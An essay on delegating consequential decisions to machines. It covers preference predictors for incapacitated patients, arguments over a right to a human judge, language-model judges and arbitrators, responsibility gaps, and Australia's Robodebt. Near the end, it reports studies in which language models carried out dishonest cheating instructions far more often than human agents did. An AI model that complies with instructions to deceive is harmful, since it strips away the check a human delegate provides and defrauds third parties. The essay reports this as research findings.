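A personalized predictor also needs access to private messages, and people often write for an audience. Someone who posts cheerful pictures from the hospital may be hiding how much she hates being there. Earp and colleagues would ask people beforehand which data they want used, and run the model on a local computer so that no data leaves the hospital. They also point out that advance directives have a similar problem, because people can feel pressure to appear religious or devoted to their families when they write one. That is fair, but a directive at least shows what someone was willing to say about treatment.

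Patients who never gave permission to use their data are a harder case. Earp and colleagues would let a relative consent for them or use only public information. The second option protects privacy better, but it relies on what people say in public, where they are most likely to be performing for others.

The training data can also misrepresent whole groups. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of different values. A model trained on past orders would reproduce the effects of both. Making it recommend these orders at the same rate for every group would erase real differences in what people want. To separate the effects of mistrust from those of values, developers would have to ask people about their wishes instead of relying on hospital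 records.

### A number at the bedside

Suppose the predictor gives a 71% chance that Rosa would refuse the ventilator, while Elena thinks she would accept it. Several critics worry that Elena would feel bound by the number, or feel she had to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to see the prediction, unless the patient was known to have wanted it used. Families who did see it would get counseling and would still share responsibility for the decision with the medical team. Relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors.

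One of the paper's anonymous reviewers objected that even an optional predictor could make relatives feel obliged to use it, especially if hospital staff were upset by departures from what the patient supposedly wanted. This worry is plausible because Albright found that a lenient recommendation changed bail judges' decisions, apparently by shielding them from blame. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small trials to measure the pressure to defer.

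Whether that pressure is bad depends partly on why Elena disagrees. If Rosa told her last month that she wanted to live to see a grandchild born, Elena knows something the predictor may not, and giving way would be a mistake. If Elena simply can't bear to lose her mother, seeing the number might help her notice that she is choosing for herself. Earp and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, though they admit the conflict could also add to her distress. Doctors could reduce the pressure by asking Elena for her prediction and her reasons before showing her the predictor's.

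The number could also relieve her, since she would no longer be the only source of the answer. But if she overrides it and her mother suffers for weeks, she may feel guiltier than if she had never seen the number. Nobody has tested these effects on relatives making real decisions.

### Deciding together

For some families, deciding together is part of caring for the patient. In Confucian ethics, as Ahmad describes it, relatives usually decide collectively, and a good decision preserves their relationships. Islamic ethics recommends consultation among the patient, family and doctors. A program that predicted Rosa's preference, however accurately, would seem to leave out what matters most in these traditions.

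Earp and colleagues reply that they want the predictor to inform this conversation, not replace it. This answers critics of their proposed tool but doesn't defend full delegation. Keeping the conversation may also reduce accuracy. Christopher Riddle argues that a predictor can avoid human errors only if people don't interfere, and Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because a tool can be useful without being used to full advantage. They are right, but Vaccaro's meta-analysis suggests that if the predictor is much better than the family, adding the family will usually make the result worse.

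Some patients have no family to consult. In Sim's study, six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. For such patients, the alternative to a predictor may be a doctor or public guardian who has never spoken with them. Using a predictor would not take the decision away from a relative, but these patients would also have nobody to notice when it was wrong.

### Which choice should it predict?

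Ben Schwan argues that a predictor should forecast the choice that best fits a patient's values and fundamental commitments, even if she would actually choose differently. For example, someone who wants to live but is terrified of needles might refuse an injection that would save her. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan, and conclude that she should get the injection if she is unconscious and can't feel the fear.

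That answer is attractive, but it makes accuracy much harder to measure. The imaginary cases record people's choices, including those made from fear or misunderstanding. If the predicted answer is "accept" and the person chooses "refuse", the test counts an error, even if accepting fits her values better. Developers would need another way to establish her commitments, such as a long interview, which people could interpret differently. The 68% and 70.6% figures both concern predicted answers, not fidelity to deeper commitments.

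It also gives more power to whoever interprets the values. A relative or developer who thinks Rosa's refusal was just fear can overrule what she would have said. This is reasonable for a refusal of needles, since most people would later agree that it was fear. It is much riskier for a refusal of life support, which one person may see as despair and another as the considered end of an independent life.

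Sometimes a patient's reasons may not settle which treatment to choose. If a ventilator and comfort care were on a par for Rosa in Chang's sense, and she never committed to either, a predictor could at most forecast which she would have committed to. On Chang's account, neither Elena nor the machine can make that commitment for her now. Elena could then choose either one without going against her mother's reasons, so Rosa would lose little if Elena decided.

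### Asking the patient earlier

The alternative to prediction is to ask people before they lose capacity. Funer and Hempeler, in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, argue that following a patient's deliberate statement respects her autonomy more than following even a highly accurate prediction. They want developers to put more effort into helping people plan their care. Ahn's results give some practical support, since a person's earlier answer to a question was far more informative than a model's general picture of her.

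However, advance directives have a disappointing record. Earp and colleagues point to decades of campaigns that persuaded few people to write them. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences decisions at the end of life or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Directives go out of date, doctors can't find them, or they don't cover the patient's situation. Better software could help with the first two problems, but nobody can foresee every combination of illness and prognosis.

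Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose combining the two approaches. The predictor would draft a directive while the patient was still competent, and she could correct and approve it. Suppose Rosa's draft at 70 had said she would refuse a ventilator if she had dementia. She could have changed it to accept one for two weeks. Once she approved it, the statement would be hers, even though a machine wrote the first version. Developers would also learn where the predictor was wrong, which they can't learn from patients who never recover.

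This is the best use of a personalized predictor, because it turns a guess into something the patient has authorized. It works only if people read the draft carefully. Someone who approves 30 prefilled answers in two minutes has mostly accepted the machine's defaults, so the software should ask the most important questions before showing its predictions. The patient could also say whether situations the document doesn't cover should be decided by the predictor, by Elena, or by the predictor unless Elena overrules it.

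### Who benefits when a relative decides?

Wendler, Rid and colleagues published a survey in 2016 about a predictor that would make surrogates more accurate. Of the patients surveyed, 54% wanted their families to receive its prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected, and 15% didn't want it used at all. So most wanted both the predictor and their families involved. But many patients who want their families involved say the reason is that their families know what they would want. In survey research, only about 22% gave priority to keeping the family involved when the family didn't know.

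For most patients, a relative's decision therefore seems to be valuable mainly as a means to the right treatment, so a more accurate predictor would reduce its value. For a minority, it is valuable for its own sake. If Rosa was one of them, letting a machine decide would go against her wishes even if it chose the treatment she would have chosen. Substituted judgment itself would then be a reason to leave the decision with Elena.

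Deciding can also matter to Elena as a last thing she does for her mother, or it can be a burden she would gladly give up. Her interest deserves some weight, but Rosa is the one a mistake would harm. If a predictor were right about 78 of 100 such patients and relatives were right about 68, then giving relatives the final say would leave ten more patients with treatment they would have refused or without treatment they wanted. No test has yet shown a gap that large. If one did, it would be hard to justify those ten mistakes by what deciding means to relatives, unless the patients would have accepted the risk for their relatives' sake.

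## Is there a right to be judged by a human being?

Patients can sometimes say in advance who or what should decide for them, but people judged by the state usually can't. When Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she didn't get the assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq retells this story, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to show why a right to a human decision is appealing. He then argues that none of the usual grounds for such a right supports it in general.

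People choose the data, the target and the cutoff for every predictor, so a right to human involvement at some stage would change nothing. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a person must consider someone's case after the machine has classified them.

### Correcting mistakes

Accuracy alone gives little support for this right, since predictors often make fewer mistakes than officials in the high-volume decisions Huq has in mind, such as bail. But Taylor knew of an error in the database, and it seems reasonable to let people in her position appeal to a human being.

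Huq answers that people with bad claims will appeal too, and some of them will win. Suppose a housing program turns down 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and that 40 of those 50 appeal, along with 300 of the other 950. If reviewers accept 80% of the good claims and 15% of the bad ones, they correct 32 mistakes and make 45 new ones. With a fixed budget, each new mistake may deny a home to someone who qualifies. Huq also expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claims.

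But the result depends on what the reviewers do. If they check only whether the record belongs to the applicant, they might accept six of the bad claims (2%), and appeals would remove 26 mistakes overall. Much of Huq's evidence against human review concerns officials who adjusted a risk score because they disagreed with it. Checking whether a record is false is a different task, and people may be much better at it.

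Huq also argues that new facts often can't matter because the law has already fixed which facts count, as it does with a speed limit. That doesn't answer Taylor, whose complaint was that the information about her was wrong. Huq prefers auditing and repairing the whole system to correcting one case at a time. But an agency can do both, and appeals are one way to find out what needs repair.

These considerations support a right to have a person check the record. But they are still about accuracy, so if software became better than people at spotting false records, software could do the checking.

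### Being heard and getting reasons

Some people value taking part in a decision even when it doesn't change the result. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker necessarily shows them more respect than a machine would. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger reviews your failings, perhaps in public, and quickly ranks you against others. The stranger may also dislike you. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might damage people's dignity less, and that the wish for a human judge may be a matter of taste that our children won't share.

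This is a fair criticism of hearings like the five-minute video calls in Angelova's bail study, but a court can also respond by improving them. Giving each defendant half an hour with a judge would cost about six times as much, and whether that is worth paying for depends partly on how much it matters to be heard.

A state that locks someone up or refuses them help may also owe them its reasons. Huq replies that officials often give none. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away most appeals without explanation. He adds that there are reasons behind a machine's decisions, which are the ones its designers had when they chose its data and goals.

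But those reasons aren't about the particular person. A defendant who loses three points on New York's bail card for having no phone number can see why he lost them and correct the card if it is wrong. If his score comes from a large neural network, he may learn only what its designers were trying to achieve. The demand for reasons is therefore a good objection to opaque predictors, but a points table can satisfy that demand better than a judge who explains nothing.

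### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality, so the right covers more than statistical calibration. Cary Coglianese, in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), takes the underlying idea to be a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right.

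Huq thinks machines are unsuitable when there is too little data, when nobody can measure the outcome that matters, and when the decision has an ethical component. He counts bail among the decisions machines could make, but bail also has an ethical component. His argument therefore supports delegating a bail decision only if people have already settled how to weigh one kind of error against another.

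In *Robophobia*, Andrew Keane Woods thinks much of the resistance to machine decisions is bias. In one survey he cites, judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous car than to a human-operated one for the same conduct, and awarded the injured person more money. In other studies, patients preferred a human provider even when researchers told them the machine was more effective. Woods argues that we should judge a machine by whether it does better than the people it would replace, not by whether it has flaws.

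Comparing people and machines fairly can be difficult. Woods compares Tesla's claim of one crash per 3.34 million miles of semi-autonomous driving with a national figure of one per 492,000 miles. Drivers use such software mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, so the comparison unfairly favors the software. Preferring a human judge also isn't a bias if there is a good reason for it unrelated to results.

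### The gatecrashers

One possible reason for such a right is that the state should judge people by what they have done rather than by what similar people do. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi describe Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who objected that his risk score reflected other people's reoffending and not facts about him. Wisconsin's supreme court let the sentencing judge use the score as additional information, but not as the deciding factor.

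The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a case that isolates this worry. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organizer sues one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Most people still think the spectator should win. If the figure were enough to hold him liable, it would be enough against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

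Now suppose that only one spectator paid. The chance that any particular person didn't pay rises to 99.9%, and suing everyone would wrong one person instead of 499. That should satisfy anyone who was worried only about the number of mistakes. Courts regularly accept weaker evidence. In the original case, if an eyewitness who is right nine times out of ten said that the man climbed the fence, the chance that he didn't pay would be only about 90%. Yet many people would be more comfortable relying on the eyewitness than on the 99.9% statistic.

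Huq draws on an explanation by David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher. If the man had paid, the witness would probably have said so, but the statistics would have been almost the same. This difference affects whether people have a reason to pay. Suppose admission costs $20 and anyone who loses in court pays $50. If the court relies on the witness, gatecrashing costs an average of $45 and paying costs an average of $25, including the one-in-ten risk of losing $50 by mistake. If the court relies on the 99.9% statistic, gatecrashing costs $50 and paying costs $70, so nobody has a reason to pay.

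Huq accepts that judging people by statistics deters them less well, but he doesn't think this creates a right to a human judge. He thinks the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not to the person on trial. This seems too quick, because the one spectator who paid has a complaint of his own. He obeyed the law, and it made no difference to how the court treated him.

Huq's other replies are stronger. Software could use individual evidence, such as a video of the fence, and a judge who believes that men with jobs and families usually come back to court is relying on a statistic, probably a less accurate one than the software's. Most official predictors also forecast what someone will do, which nobody can have witnessed. Whether a person or a machine predicts if a defendant will return, the forecast has to draw on how people have behaved before.

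He also points out that governments use population statistics to justify seatbelt laws, and asks why they shouldn't do the same for bail. But seatbelt laws impose the same small burden on everyone, whereas detention takes away one person's liberty to protect others. Some of the gatecrasher problem also remains when a forecast depends on things a defendant can't change, such as his age, rather than things he can avoid, such as another bench warrant. This is a reason to be careful about which factors both judges and predictors use.

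### Judges who could be defendants

A different argument would still apply if the machine were always right. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, hold that judge and judged should in principle be able to change places. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, judgment should be a form of self-rule, so those who judge should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
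2. A machine can't stand trial or suffer a sentence.
3. Some judgments should therefore stay with people, even if machines would make them better.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members can look at the defendant and think that they might have been in his place. They add that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. One of those ends could be restraint, since people who might face a punishment themselves have a reason not to make it cruel. Legislators who set the rules for sentencing software would still have that reason, because the software could sentence them or their children.

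Many human judges also meet the standard only formally. A citizen who hears deportation cases can never face deportation, and a judge with a secure salary is unlikely to need a housing voucher. Making software liable to prosecution would satisfy the formal requirement, but the software still wouldn't know what ten years in prison are like for a human being. That knowledge may be what people want from a judge, and even humans have it to varying degrees.

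Woods notes that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say they are trying to rationalize an intuition. Moral arguments often begin with intuitions, so this isn't a fault in itself. But their argument gives someone who doesn't share the intuition little reason to accept more mistaken convictions for its sake.

### Mercy and condemnation

In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. One could defend the second claim with the example of a program that shortens the sentence of every defendant who is dying. The shorter sentence is then what the rules prescribe, whereas mercy seems to require someone who could justly impose the full sentence and decides not to.

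Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of mercy can't support a right to a human judge. This doesn't follow. A prisoner with no right to a pardon could still have a right to put his case to someone who can grant one.

Huq's evidence about discretion is a better objection. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. A judge who is free to show mercy can save it for defendants who remind her of her own children. Letting judges shorten a machine's recommended sentence but never lengthen it would prevent extra harshness, but it wouldn't make the mercy fairer.

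Unlike a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, a criminal sentence also expresses condemnation, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965. If condemning someone requires an attitude toward what he did, and software has no attitudes, then software could calculate a prison term but couldn't condemn anyone by imposing it.

The best reply is that the community does the condemning. A judge who privately thinks a mandatory sentence is absurd still has to impose it, and the sentence still expresses the law's disapproval. Software could perhaps work out the sentence on the community's behalf, and a person could pronounce it. This reply is more convincing when the law fixes the sentence than when it allows anything from two years to twenty. When the law allows a range, the community hasn't yet decided how strongly to condemn this particular crime, and a victim could reasonably object that nobody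 ever decided. The argument also applies only to punishment, because bail courts and housing offices shouldn't be condemning anyone.

### Different decisions, not better or worse ones

Solove and Matsumi object to comparing humans and machines on a single scale. Machines give more weight to what can be counted, so using them changes which considerations matter. A college could select students very consistently by grades and test scores alone, but it may also want unusual talents, a range of interests and a balanced class, and to make occasional exceptions. Solove and Matsumi think machines are poor at this sort of deliberate inconsistency.

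They also deny that a prison sentence can be accurate. The question of whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long he should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. Even his risk of reoffending isn't fixed, because it depends partly on what happens to him in prison and afterward. A court that adopts a tool for predicting reoffending may give that risk too much weight simply because it now has a number for it.

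This is a strong objection to calling a sentencing algorithm "more accurate" without saying what it predicts. It is less clearly an objection to using one, because a court could decide separately how much the risk of reoffending should affect the sentence. A human judge has to make that choice too, though often without stating it.

Solove and Matsumi claim that inconsistency can be a virtue, because a bias that comes and goes does less harm than one that applies every time. This is true when people get several chances. Suppose ten employers each have an even chance of unfairly rejecting an applicant, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same software, an unfair rejection by one means she is rejected by all of them.

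A defendant usually has only one sentencing judge, so inconsistency doesn't protect him in this way, and his sentence depends on which judge he gets. Consistent bias is also easier to find and correct. An auditor can run thousands of made-up cases through a program and change it everywhere at once, but can't do either with a hundred judges.

### Not knowing what "better" is

Courtney Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2025) raises a problem for the view that people are owed only the better decision. Judges often experience "normative uncertainty": they are unsure which values or principles should govern a case, and so unsure which decision would be better. Cox argues that most automation requires designers to fix in advance much of what it would be rational to leave open.

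Suppose a judge is 60% confident that punishment should fit the seriousness of the crime, which would mean six years in this case, and 40% confident that it should aim at reform, which would mean two. She could respect her uncertainty by weighting the two answers by her confidence, which gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 years. But neither theory recommends 4.4 years, so she would struggle to justify it by either one. People often defend human judges on the ground that they can explain themselves, but as Cox also argues, a judge who responds rationally to normative uncertainty may not be able to give the kind of explanation that people demand of machines.

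Software could represent uncertainty too, by using the same 60% and 40% weights or by referring a case to a person whenever the two theories disagree by more than a year. This would improve on a single fixed goal, but someone would still have to choose the theories and the weights, and the next case might involve a consideration that nobody had thought of. A judge can change her mind about what matters while listening to a defendant. Huq concedes that this openness may be valuable because it lets the law develop, though he thinks other institutions could provide it.

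A judge who is open to changing her mind may give two people different sentences for the same crime in the same week. Legislatures fix standards in advance partly to prevent this, and they did so long before computers. Cox's argument is therefore most persuasive for new or contested questions. It gives much less reason to keep a person deciding whether a tenant's income is below a legal limit.

### Do people find machine hearings fair?

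Courts also need people to accept their decisions. Research on procedural justice suggests that people obey the law partly because they think it treats them fairly, although some researchers have recently challenged that evidence. If people thought machine hearings were unfair, courts would have a practical reason to keep human judges even if the philosophical arguments failed.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this in two experiments that gave American participants written scenarios about a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentence. The person in the scenario always lost, according to a summary by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023): he got no refund for a damaged camera, no bail, or the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing,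 and whether the reasoning was easy to understand.

Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both human and algorithmic judges, so making the algorithm easier to understand or adding a hearing could narrow the gap. An algorithm with these features could seem as fair as a human judge without them. This is encouraging for machine judges where people now get no hearing, but it doesn't show that they would seem as fair as a human judge who offered the same hearing and equally clear reasons.

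Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than beliefs about whether the person had a voice or the judge understood his position. If that is right, evidence that algorithms are more accurate could eventually close much of the gap. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants were imagining someone else's case. A person who has just lost his own liberty may care more about being heard and understood.

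A feeling of fairness can also be mistaken. An article in *The Nation* (2026) objects that robot judges compute but don't deliberate, and so can't give people the experience of being listened to. A hearing that had no effect on the result would be a sham, however much people liked it. A court could test a robot judge for this by running the same cases with and without the defendant's best argument and checking whether the decisions changed when they should. That test would be hard to run on human judges, some of whom may also have made up their minds beforehand. Even a machine that passed might not satisfy *The Nation*'s critic, who wants a listener and not only a procedure that responds to arguments.

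Many people seem content to have private disputes settled without a human judge. Coglianese points to eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. But the stakes in these disputes are much lower than in a criminal case, where the defendant could go to prison.

### Language models as judges and arbitrators

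Most of the algorithms in these debates were risk scores, which can't process legal arguments. Language models can, and researchers have begun to compare them with judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war crimes case that an earlier experiment had put to US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favored him. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the result for the judges.

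Whether the judges or GPT-4o judged better depends on one's side in the dispute about mercy. The details that made the defendant sympathetic had no legal relevance, so someone who wants judges to follow the law should prefer the model. Someone who thinks a good judge responds to the whole person might prefer the judges, though sympathy that helps one defendant can leave a less likable one with a harsher result. The experiment can't settle this dispute, which is a small example of the uncertainty Cox describes. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might behave differently.

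Reports that machine judges are already in use can be misleading. Chen and colleagues describe Estonia as building a system to decide small claims under €7,000. That description goes back to press reports from 2019, and Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge. In China, software recommends precedents and helps judges draft their decisions, so it is a decision aid rather than a judge.

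In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which warning people about a risk score's limitations had no significant effect on their decisions, so telling arbitrators to be careful may not be enough to make them review the drafts critically.

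Companies that use this service have agreed to it, usually because they want a quick and inexpensive answer. If they have any right to a human decision, they have waived it. A defendant at a bail hearing has not, so even if AI arbitration became very popular, that wouldn't show that a court may use it on him.

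## Who answers for a decision that a machine made?

When the American Arbitration Association's software drafts a decision, a human arbitrator issues it, so a company that loses because of a mistake knows whom to complain about. It is harder to say whether the arbitrator is responsible for the software's mistake, partly because "responsible" can mean at least four things.

Suppose a driver has the first seizure of his life and hits a parked car. He caused the damage, and he is also answerable for it, which means the parked car's owner can ask him to justify what he did and he owes her a reply. He is blameworthy if a doctor had told him not to drive, but not if he had no warning. He may be liable either way, meaning he or his insurer has to pay. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car may have to pay for the harm it does even when nobody was careless.

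When a person makes a decision, all four usually fall on that person. Delegating the decision to a machine can spread them among several people, and some philosophers think it can leave nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was concerned with machines that go on learning after their makers have finished with them. Suppose a hospital lets such a program decide which emergency patients can go home, and it sends home a woman who then dies of an infection. The argument runs as follows:

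1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody had enough of either. The developers couldn't predict what the program would learn, the managers had tested it and found it safer than the doctors, and the doctor on duty had no power to overrule it.
3. The program can't deserve blame.
4. Yet someone seems to deserve blame, as a careless doctor would have.

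Matthias thought we would have to either accept the gap in responsibility or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets and concludes that using them would be wrong.

The fourth step is the weakest. If a careful doctor had missed the same infection, few people would insist that someone deserved blame. An odd mistake isn't evidence that anybody was at fault, though the program's mistake may seem different because no doctor would have made it. The family may want someone to blame, but they may be wrong to think that anyone is at fault.

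The second step depends on what had to be foreseeable. Suppose the doctors would wrongly send home 100 patients a year, while the program wrongly sends home 40, including 15 whom the doctors would have caught. The managers can't know who those 15 will be, but they know there will be some. They also control whether the hospital uses the program.

### Answering for the choice to delegate

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to delegate answers for that choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that an AI system makes decisions only because an organization decided to use it for them. The hospital's managers can justify their choice by explaining that the program catches 75 patients the doctors would have missed and misses 15 the doctors would have caught. This probably clears the managers of blame,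 but they still owe that explanation to the families of those 15 patients.

If the managers had skipped the tests, or ignored a warning that the program did badly with pregnant women, they would be to blame for more than a bad purchase. Much of what looks like a responsibility gap may be ordinary negligence of this kind. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program to sort its applications. The program had learned from the school's past admissions, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had. The school may not have intended or predicted this, but it could have checked whom the program was rejecting.

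The reply works less well when many people each make a small part of the choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an organization often buys a system after other people have made many of the important decisions about it. The vendor may not know how a hospital will use its program, and the hospital may not know what data the vendor left out. Each can then have a fair excuse for a harm that neither would have caused alone. Large organizations had this problem long before computers, and they can reduce it by naming one person who has to find out both things before the system goes into use.

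### Paying without blame

Someone can also owe compensation without deserving blame. New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public fund since 1974, regardless of fault. In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, manufacturers have to pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they were careful.

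This helps the family in the hospital example only if the program was defective, which would be hard to show when it misses fewer infections than doctors do. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not a loan or welfare payment that someone was wrongly denied.

Liability without fault can discourage the use of accurate machines if it applies only to them. Suppose the doctors wrongly send home 100 patients a year and the program would wrongly send home 40. The hospital must pay $500,000 for each of the program's mistakes, but it pays that amount for a doctor's mistake only if the doctor was careless, as in ten of the 100 cases. The program would then cost the hospital $20 million a year and the doctors $5 million, so the hospital would save $15 million by keeping the doctors, even though they make 60 more mistakes. If the hospital had to pay for every mistake by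 either, the doctors would cost it $50 million and the program would be cheaper.

A family may want an admission of wrongdoing as well as money, but nobody can honestly give them that admission if nobody did wrong.

### When a gap might be welcome

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it is sometimes good if nobody is to blame. He means choices in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. If two patients have an equal claim to the last bed in intensive care, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, though she did nothing wrong. Letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt.

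Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) observe in *Strange Loops* that we may prefer full automation for some high-stakes allocations because we don't want anyone judging who deserves what. People already use lotteries for some choices of this kind.

The doctor can be deeply sorry about a patient's death without having chosen to turn him away, so sparing her the guilt of that choice need not make her callous. A more serious worry is that letting a program allocate the beds would remove pressure on the hospital to avoid such choices, because doctors who have to turn patients away will demand more beds. The hospital could address this by relieving the doctor of the choice and keeping its board answerable for the number of beds.

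Danaher's argument covers only tragic choices, and most delegated decisions aren't tragic. If a bank refuses a loan because its software confused two customers, the bank has made an error, and sparing its managers discomfort about it has no obvious benefit.

### Does answering matter if it changes nothing?

People who have to explain their decisions may make fewer mistakes. We can test whether answerability has any other value by imagining two benefits offices that use the same program and wrongly refuse three of every 100 applicants. One office sends people only the result. At the other, a named official has to meet anyone who asks and explain the decision. The meetings never change a result, so the offices remain equally accurate.

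The second office still seems better, partly because an applicant who learns that she earned $40 too much last month can plan around the limit. If the explanation were of no use to her, the only remaining difference would be that someone with power over her had to face her and account for how the office used that power. After a fatal medical error, families often ask for an explanation and an apology even though nothing can undo the death. Many of them also say they want to protect other patients, so their wishes are only partial evidence that answerability matters for its own sake.

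A skeptic could say that we prefer the second office out of habit. In ordinary life, people who have to explain their decisions make fewer mistakes, so we may keep valuing explanations even in an imaginary case where they prevent none. We have no theorem comparable to I. J. Good's on free information that could prove the skeptic wrong. If explanations do have value of their own, it is probably modest. Suppose each office has 10,000 applicants a year, and the money spent on meetings could instead reduce wrongful refusals from 300 to 200. An official could hardly justify the 100 extra refusals to the people affected by saying that the money paid for explanations in person.

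Usually, however, an office doesn't have to choose. The official in the second office explains decisions she didn't make, much as a government minister answers for the work of a department. An office can therefore delegate decisions fully and still have someone answer for them. The need for an answerable person is a better reason to assign someone to the program than to replace the program with a person. That person must know enough about the program to answer for its decisions, which is easier with a points table than with an opaque model.

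### How delegating changes the person who delegates

People may also behave worse when they can delegate a decision to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a program report it. The researchers varied how those participants instructed the program.

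| How the participant reported the roll | Honest reports |
|---|---|
| Reported it personally | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about half |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Writing the rule "if the die shows two, report six" means spelling out a lie, but a person can get the same result by moving a dial toward "profit" without stating one, and can perhaps tell herself that the program worked out the details. Honesty fell most when the instructions were vaguest, so how people delegate seems to matter at least as much as whether they delegate.

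The stakes were small and only the researchers lost money, so the percentages may not apply to a company or a government office. But a manager who tells pricing software to maximize revenue also sets a goal and leaves the method open.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But human agents fully carried out dishonest instructions in about 25% to 40% of cases, while the language models did so in roughly 60% to 95%. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat on that particular task reduced cheating the most but didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. A human delegate might object to a dishonest instruction, and an employer who replaces that person with obedient software loses this protection, even if the software makes fewer honest mistakes.

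### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt program is the best-known example of a government using a machine to accuse people of owing it money. Welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks and received less when they earned more. The government had long compared those reports with annual income from tax records, and from 2015 it automated the process. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain the difference, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

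Under a simplified version of the payment rules, an unemployed person gets A$500 every two weeks, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. A woman is out of work for 26 weeks and correctly collects A$500 thirteen times. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 every two weeks and stops claiming. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 every two weeks. The system uses this average as her income while she was unemployed, which would have entitled her to only A$50 each time. It calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times and sends her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

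Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but many people on unemployment benefits have irregular ones. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

So Robodebt was inaccurate as well as unaccountable, and its history can't help us decide whether to give up accountability for accuracy. It didn't involve a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense either, because the program only did arithmetic and anyone could have predicted the result. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would probably be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard individual appeals began ruling that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted those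 rulings without appealing, but kept sending other people bills calculated in the same way.

The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to repay that money and cancel the rest. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

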